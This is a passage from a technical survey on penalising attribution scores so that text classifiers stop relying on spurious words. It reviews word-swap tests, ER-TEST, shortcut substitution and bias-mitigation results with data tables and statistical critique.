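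Inserting the word into harmless posts can reveal that the model relies on it, which an insult in the post would hide. A developer might add "I watched the football yesterday" to each harmless post and "I watched the news yesterday" to a copy of it. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of "football" from the effect of adding a sentence.

Deleting the word is easiest but often leaves a broken sentence. To measure how much this matters, Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, fine-tuned several small language models on film reviews, news topics and software issue reports, then deleted or rewrote the word with the highest attribution score. They used one language model to check whether the original and edited texts implied each other, and another to check that the edited text was not much less natural than the original.

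Deleting the top word changed the label predicted by DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, for 17.6% of the film reviews, but the change passed both checks for only 1.7% of the reviews. When a language model replaced or removed the word while keeping the sentence grammatical, the label changed for 7.1% of the reviews, and the change passed both checks for 2.5% of the reviews. Rewriting therefore found more valid failures, even though deletion changed far more labels before the checks.

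Human raters judged a sample from all the tasks and found only 19% of the deletions both fluent and faithful to the original label, compared with 74% of the rewrites. They agreed with the automatic check on meaning for 95% of the changes it accepted, but they also thought the label was unchanged in 66 of the 108 cases it rejected, so the verified failure rates may be too low. The top word in a film review is often one that matters to the label, such as "superb". Deleting "football" should change the meaning less often, but it can still leave the sentence ungrammatical.

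Fluent replacements also helped with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b. Deleting or masking words had made many texts abnormal for this model, but when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editing models filled the gaps, only 1% to 11% of the short film reviews were abnormal. Those editing models were meant to reverse the label, though, and a test for a spurious word needs an editing method that keeps the label, like the rewriting step in UNMASK.

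Averaging signed changes can also hide a word's effect. In the second counterexample, inserting "football" raises the output by 1 next to "commentator" and lowers it by 1 next to "stadium". If both contexts are equally common, the average change is 0 but the average *absolute* change is 1. The developer should therefore report absolute changes or the share of labels that flip, and examine each context separately.

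Interpreting the results also requires testing a model trained in the same way without the penalty, and swapping words that should matter. If replacing "football" and replacing an insult with a neutral word both change the output half as much as they do in the model without the penalty, the penalty has made the model less sensitive in general. A successful penalty would reduce the effect of "football" and leave the effect of the insult about the same.

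A developer can run swaps on unlabelled posts from the target corpus, as long as the replacement clearly doesn't change the correct label. Each comparison takes two forward passes. If the predicted label flips in 5% of 400 independent posts, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop in reliance. Posts from the training corpus can't replace target posts in this test, because they may contain "football" only in contexts where the penalty has already worked.

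## What causes the gains on new data

Even if word swaps confirm that a penalised model no longer uses "football", the model must still base its labels on other features, and these may predict the correct labels in new data no better than "football" did. A higher score on a target corpus doesn't show that these features are more reliable, because the score can rise for reasons unrelated to the penalised words.

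*ER-TEST* has the largest set of results on new data. In it, Joshi and colleagues pushed attribution scores towards 1 for words in human rationales and towards 0 for all other words. This changes far more than a penalty on "football", because it also lowers the scores of every neutral word and raises those of the rationale words.

### Training scores to match rationales

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-Base on short film reviews for sentiment and on sentence pairs for inference, with λ = 1 and three seeds. They tried three scores: input times gradient, attention in the last layer, and the output of a learned extractor, a model trained to mark the important words. They combined each score with each of six losses: squared, absolute, Huber, ranking, cross-entropy and KL divergence. The last two treat the scores as probabilities.

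They then used three kinds of test:

- **Unseen datasets:** product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp, long film reviews, and MNLI, a second inference dataset.
- **Contrast sets:** groups of texts that differ by small edits to the meaning. A model passes only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.
- **Templates:** artificial sentences that test vocabulary, logic, names and robustness to changes such as typos.

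In-domain accuracy on short film reviews was close to the ordinary model's 94.2% for all 18 combinations, but results on other datasets varied. The table gives accuracy on long film reviews, where the ordinary model scored 89.8 ± 6.8.

| Loss | Input times gradient | Attention | Learned extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 90.0 ± 5.6 | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 82.5 ± 8.2 |
| Absolute | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 94.5 ± 0.5 |
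| Huber | 91.8 ± 3.8 | 96.0 ± 0.0 | 88.7 ± 6.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 92.0 ± 7.0 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 74.7 ± 14.5 |
| KL divergence | 93.0 ± 2.2 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 91.0 ± 6.1 |
| Ranking | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 95.5 ± 0.7 | 91.8 ± 5.9 |

The learned extractor did worst overall, in one case 15 points below the ordinary model. Joshi and colleagues suggest this is because they didn't train it to be faithful. It learned to mark the words that people mark, whether or not the classifier used them.

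Input times gradient with the squared loss improved macro-F1 on MNLI by eight points. It also raised the in-domain score from 76.2 to 79.0, so the model may have improved on MNLI simply because it learned the task better. The contrast sets support this explanation for sentiment but not for inference. With input times gradient and the absolute loss, the model passed 81.5% of the film-review groups, up from 73.9% without the penalty. For inference, it passed about 17% of the groups with or without the penalty.

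### How firm these gains are

The ordinary model's result on long film reviews is an unreliable baseline. Accuracies of 82.0%, 93.5% and 94.0% would give exactly the published average and standard deviation. If the three runs had these accuracies, two came within about two points of the 95.5% achieved with the absolute loss, and one bad run accounts for most of the gain.

Joshi and colleagues used one-sided t-tests and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. They name input times gradient with the absolute loss as an example of a significant improvement. But its p-values, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, are about 0.14 for long film reviews, 0.12 for Amazon, 0.12 for Yelp and 0.08 for MNLI. The ordinary runs varied so much that even 100% accuracy in every penalised run on long film reviews would have given a p-value of 0.06.

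Testing 18 combinations on four unseen datasets also makes 72 comparisons, so three or four would pass by chance if no penalty worked. By the published figures, four pass, all on MNLI with input times gradient. All four are measured against the same three ordinary runs, so unusually low scores in those runs could have inflated all four gains. Still, five of the six losses gained at least six points in that setting, so some improvement on MNLI is likely.

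The stopping rule may have contributed too. Joshi and colleagues decided when to stop training based on the total held-out loss, which includes the penalty, so penalised and ordinary models may have trained for different lengths of time.

### The same method with group names

An appendix to *ER-TEST* describes an experiment closer to penalising a word list. Joshi and colleagues trained on Stormfront posts, with a target of 0 for group names and 1 for all other words. They used input times gradient with five of the losses. The table gives the false-positive gap between groups, where lower is better.

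| Loss | Stormfront | HatEval | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Huber | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| Ranking | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Every loss except ranking made the gap worse on all three corpora, possibly because of how the scores were rescaled. Each score was multiplied by 100 and squashed into the range from 0 to 1, which turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5. A group name therefore gets close to its target of 0 only if its raw score is negative, meaning the name counts against the correct label. In a harmless post, that makes the name evidence of hate, and most Stormfront posts are harmless. The ranking loss avoids this because it is already zero when all words have equal scores.

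This problem doesn't affect Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, which pushes the raw score towards zero. But it shows that a loss can reward the wrong behaviour even when the word list is sensible.

The ranking loss also raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%, a gain well above the variation between runs. But hateful posts are a small minority on Gab, so a model can gain accuracy there by flagging fewer posts. On HatEval, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

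### Better results without a change in reliance

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the sentiment experiment with the same model, the absolute loss and 15 seeds. They penalised one score and then examined the model with others to test whether the penalty changed which words the model used or only the penalised score.

They penalised last-layer attention, input times gradient, or attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They kept other scores for checking, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. They measured how well a score matched the rationales by the probability that a rationale word scores higher than a word outside the rationale, so random scores would get 50%.

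They trained the models in two ways. Joint training adds the penalty to the classification loss in the usual way, with settings chosen for classification. Constrained training solves

minimise L_class subject to L_expl ≤ b,

where L_expl measures the mismatch between scores and rationales, and b is close to the lowest mismatch the model can reach when it trains on nothing else. This forces the scores to match, whatever it costs in classification. The table gives the match in percent and macro-F1 on each dataset.

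| Training | Match, penalised score (before → after) | Match, DecompX | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 |
| Joint, attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 |
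| Constrained, attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 |
| Constrained, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 |

With 15 seeds, the gain from input times gradient on long film reviews is 0.1 points, compared with 5.7 in *ER-TEST*. The measures differ slightly, but most of the original gain was probably noise.

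Joint training on attention gave the best results on both of the unseen datasets in the table. It raised results on long film reviews by 2.1 points (standard error 1.3) and on Yelp by 0.7 (standard error 0.3). But the DecompX match hardly changed, so the model seems to have used much the same words as before. Ferreira and colleagues found that this penalty changed the match only in the top layer. The model could process the other words in lower layers, which last-layer attention doesn't measure.

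When Ferreira and colleagues made the model rely more on rationale words, by forcing its rollout or input-times-gradient scores to match the rationales, it did worse on every dataset. They conclude that stronger reliance on these words doesn't seem to explain the gains on new data. They suggest that one benefit of the penalty is fewer bad training runs, which fits the smaller spread in results on long film reviews.

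This is strong evidence against the usual explanation for *ER-TEST*, but limited evidence about word lists. The models that relied more on rationale words also lost about three points on the short reviews they were trained for, so the constraint may have been too severe, and a moderate shift towards the right words could still help. Setting a target for every word is also far more restrictive than lowering the scores of "football" and a few others. DecompX is itself an attribution score, so swapping words would have been a more direct check.

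A developer also can't use the match with rationales to pick a good model. Among models trained the same way, neither that match nor in-domain F1 predicted F1 on long film reviews.

### Controls with the wrong words

A more direct test of whether the choice of words matters is to apply the same penalty to the wrong words. For rationales, a researcher could shuffle the marks within each review, so that the same number of words still have a target of 1. For a word list, they could replace "football" and the other listed words with random words that occur about as often, since common words add more to the penalty. If the model improves just as much, the gain comes from having a penalty and not from the choice of words.

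Harkare and colleagues ran a control of this kind by comparing their chosen tokens with random ones, and on reviews the chosen tokens did no better. *ER-TEST* provides some indirect evidence, because Joshi and colleagues varied the source and number of the rationales.

One test replaced the hand-marked rationales with two sentiment lexicons containing about 170,000 words and phrases. Every listed word in a review got a target of 1, whether or not it mattered there. With input times gradient and the absolute loss, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8%, compared with 95.5% for hand-marked rationales. The lexicons did worse on the template tests, where only one of the six combinations tested beat the ordinary model. So hand-marking may have helped with some skills, but it made no visible difference on real reviews.

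In another test, they used rationales for only part of the training data:

| Share of reviews with rationales | Accuracy on long film reviews |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 ± 6.8 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.4 ± 2.5 |
| 15%, chosen at random | 86.2 ± 2.9 |
| 50%, chosen at random | 89.8 ± 5.7 |
| 100% | 95.5 ± 1.3 |

If the model learned from rationales which words matter, its accuracy should rise steadily as it gets more rationales. Here accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Noise may explain this pattern, but it may also explain the difference between the first row and the last.

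Joshi and colleagues also compared time spent marking rationales with time spent labelling new reviews. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, they found that 30 minutes of marking rationales, enough for 16 reviews, helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615. It's hard to believe that 16 reviews could teach a model so much about which words matter. It seems more likely that the penalty has a general effect on training, or that one set of runs was unusually good or bad.

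Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data 90% had been X-rayed from the opposite direction. Doctors had marked the relevant region of each ill patient's lungs. As a control, the researchers trained networks without an attribution penalty and shuffled all the pixels outside that region during training.

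The table gives averages over ten runs. An AUC below 0.5 means that relying on the shortcut made the network do worse than chance. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, gradient | Overlap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
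| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for the original image and for the shuffled one, without using attribution scores. It had the best AUC, although its attribution scores matched the marked region less well than the ordinary network's did. GradMask matched the region best on the gradient score but classified no better than chance.

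In an artificial dataset where the shortcut was a box in a corner, better attribution did come with better accuracy. The results may differ because the box had a fixed location, while the direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the marked region. A corpus can have a similar problem, since the style of a few prolific authors affects every sentence they write. Such methods can also reduce performance when there is no shortcut to remove. In the X-ray experiment, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the X-ray direction was unrelated to illness.

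### Scores on text from another source

D-Ref uses attribution scores to choose which words to penalise from errors on target posts. If the scores are unfaithful on text unlike the training data, it may penalise the wrong words.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this with BERT on reviews from six sources. They masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell, divided by the fall when the whole input is replaced with zeros. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.6 without the top words and 0.5 for an input of zeros, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. They averaged this score over masking the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

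Masking random words had a larger effect on new data than in domain, so the higher results often seen on new data may not mean that the scores had become more faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging each method by how far it beats random scores. The table gives three of their 12 out-of-domain tests and the range of that advantage over all 12.

| Training → test | Random | Scaled attention | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
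|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews → long film reviews | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Yelp → short film reviews | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Instruments → groceries (Amazon) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Advantage over random, all 12 tests | – | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

Scaled attention was clearly the most faithful by this measure. Integrated Gradients was only slightly better than random scores, and DeepLIFT was sometimes worse. Both were also weak on in-domain data, so new data isn't the main cause of their weakness.

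The three scores led to almost the same average macro-F1 on other hate-speech corpora, with Integrated Gradients slightly ahead. If D-Ref worked by finding the right words, scaled attention should have given much better results than the other two. The faithfulness tests behind this expectation used reviews, and scores could behave differently on hate speech. Masking half of a text also leaves something that hardly resembles a review. Even so, the comparison is another sign that much of D-Ref's gain doesn't depend on which words it selects.

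### One shortcut in place of another

Even a penalty that removes the right word can leave the model worse off. Take a linear model that predicts the label from "football", "commentator" and a sound feature. Their correlations with the label are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they are correlated with one another only through the label. All variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The best weight for feature i is

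wᵢ = [rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ²)] / [1 + Σⱼ rⱼ²/(1 − rⱼ²)],

where r is a feature's correlation with the label and the sum runs over all the features that the model can use.

Removing "football" takes its term out of the sum, so the denominator falls from 8.00 to 3.74 and both remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.14. This raises the weight on the sound feature, but also the weight on "commentator", which was already larger. The table gives the average squared error in the source and in two targets. "Football" is unrelated to the label in both targets. "Commentator" is unrelated to the label in one target and has a correlation of −0.8 with it in the other.

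| Words removed | Weight on "football" | Weight on "commentator" | Weight on the sound feature | Error, source | Error, "commentator" unrelated | Error, "commentator" reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| "Football" | 0 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.68 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Removing only "football" modestly improves the model on one target and makes it slightly worse on the other. The model would fully pass a word-swap test in both cases, because "football" no longer has any effect.

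Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this pattern in image classifiers, where reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, showed the same pattern for text by planting two shortcuts in the same data and giving the training method information about only one.

In one task, BERT had to decide whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails "What the group hate most is the illness". The answer depends on whether the last words of the two sentences are synonyms or antonyms. To create the known shortcut, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some pairs with entailment and to "love" in some pairs without it. To create the hidden one, they added phrases such as "What we think" or "What we believe" to both sentences, using the same phrase twice in pairs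 with entailment and two different phrases in the others.

They didn't use attribution penalties. One of their methods weights each training example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model relying on the known shortcut assigns to the correct label. If the word "like" leads such a model to assign the correct label a probability of 0.95, the example gets a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an example without the shortcut.

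The table shows how often BERT's label agreed with each shortcut, where 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on examples with neither shortcut. Arrows go from the result with ordinary training to the result with reweighting.

| Task | Known shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
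| "And"/"or" logic | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Commonsense pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Which number is greater | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Which sum is greater | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

In all six tasks, reweighting removed the known shortcut, but BERT then relied more on the hidden one. It never became noticeably better at the tasks themselves. On the pronoun and divisibility tasks, it still did no better than chance when neither shortcut was present, so it had no reliable method to use instead.

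The logic task is the most worrying for a developer because a model that did well on clean text still followed a shortcut elsewhere. BERT solved nearly every example that had no shortcut, but when the hidden shortcut was present, the model followed it 90% of the time.

Substitution doesn't always happen. Another method, confidence regularisation, slightly reduced agreement with the hidden shortcut on the logic task and cut it from 0.73 to 0.65 on the pronoun task. But agreement with the known shortcut was still 0.68 on the pronoun task, so part of the original problem remained. An attribution penalty could behave differently from either method. However, "stayed" and "ought" moved up among Kennedy and colleagues' most influential words as "muslim" fell, which suggests that the penalty can also lead to substitution.

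Wang and colleagues found a related problem with real toxic comments. They compared ordinary BERT with a version trained on extra copies of comments in which one group's name replaced another's. For race, the extra copies cut the average effect of swapping groups from 3.17 percentage points to 0.50. But the gap between groups in false alarms grew from 0.50 to 5.88, and the gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.0 to 18.5. For gender and religion, the gap in missed toxic comments narrowed.

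The names for racial groups had almost no effect on BERT's predictions by then, but its errors were less evenly distributed across the groups than before. Comments about different groups also differ in topic, dialect and tone, and those differences can still affect a model's predictions when the names do not.

### Larger language models

These experiments tested attribution penalties on BERT-sized or smaller models. A decoder model with billions of parameters may respond differently, and a gradient penalty that more than doubles memory use is much harder to run at that size.

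Wang and colleagues also tested three decoder models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, prompting them to classify comments instead of fine-tuning them. Adding an instruction to be fair reduced the average effect of swapping groups in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 2.55 to 2.02 points for race, from 2.41 to 1.83 for gender and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion. Accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some gaps between groups widened, including the gender gap in missed toxic comments. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is a sensible baseline for any penalty on a model that can follow instructions.

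Reducing one bias in larger models can also worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that methods aimed at one social bias often made another worse, and that most experimental runs significantly reduced the models' general usefulness. Larger models kept more of their general language abilities.

Wang and colleagues excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because attribution methods traced those models' predictions mainly to the reasoning rather than to the comment. If "women" affects the reasoning and the reasoning determines the label, the word can have a low direct attribution score even though the label depends on it. A penalty could then reach zero while the model still uses the shortcut, unless it included the word's influence through the generated text.
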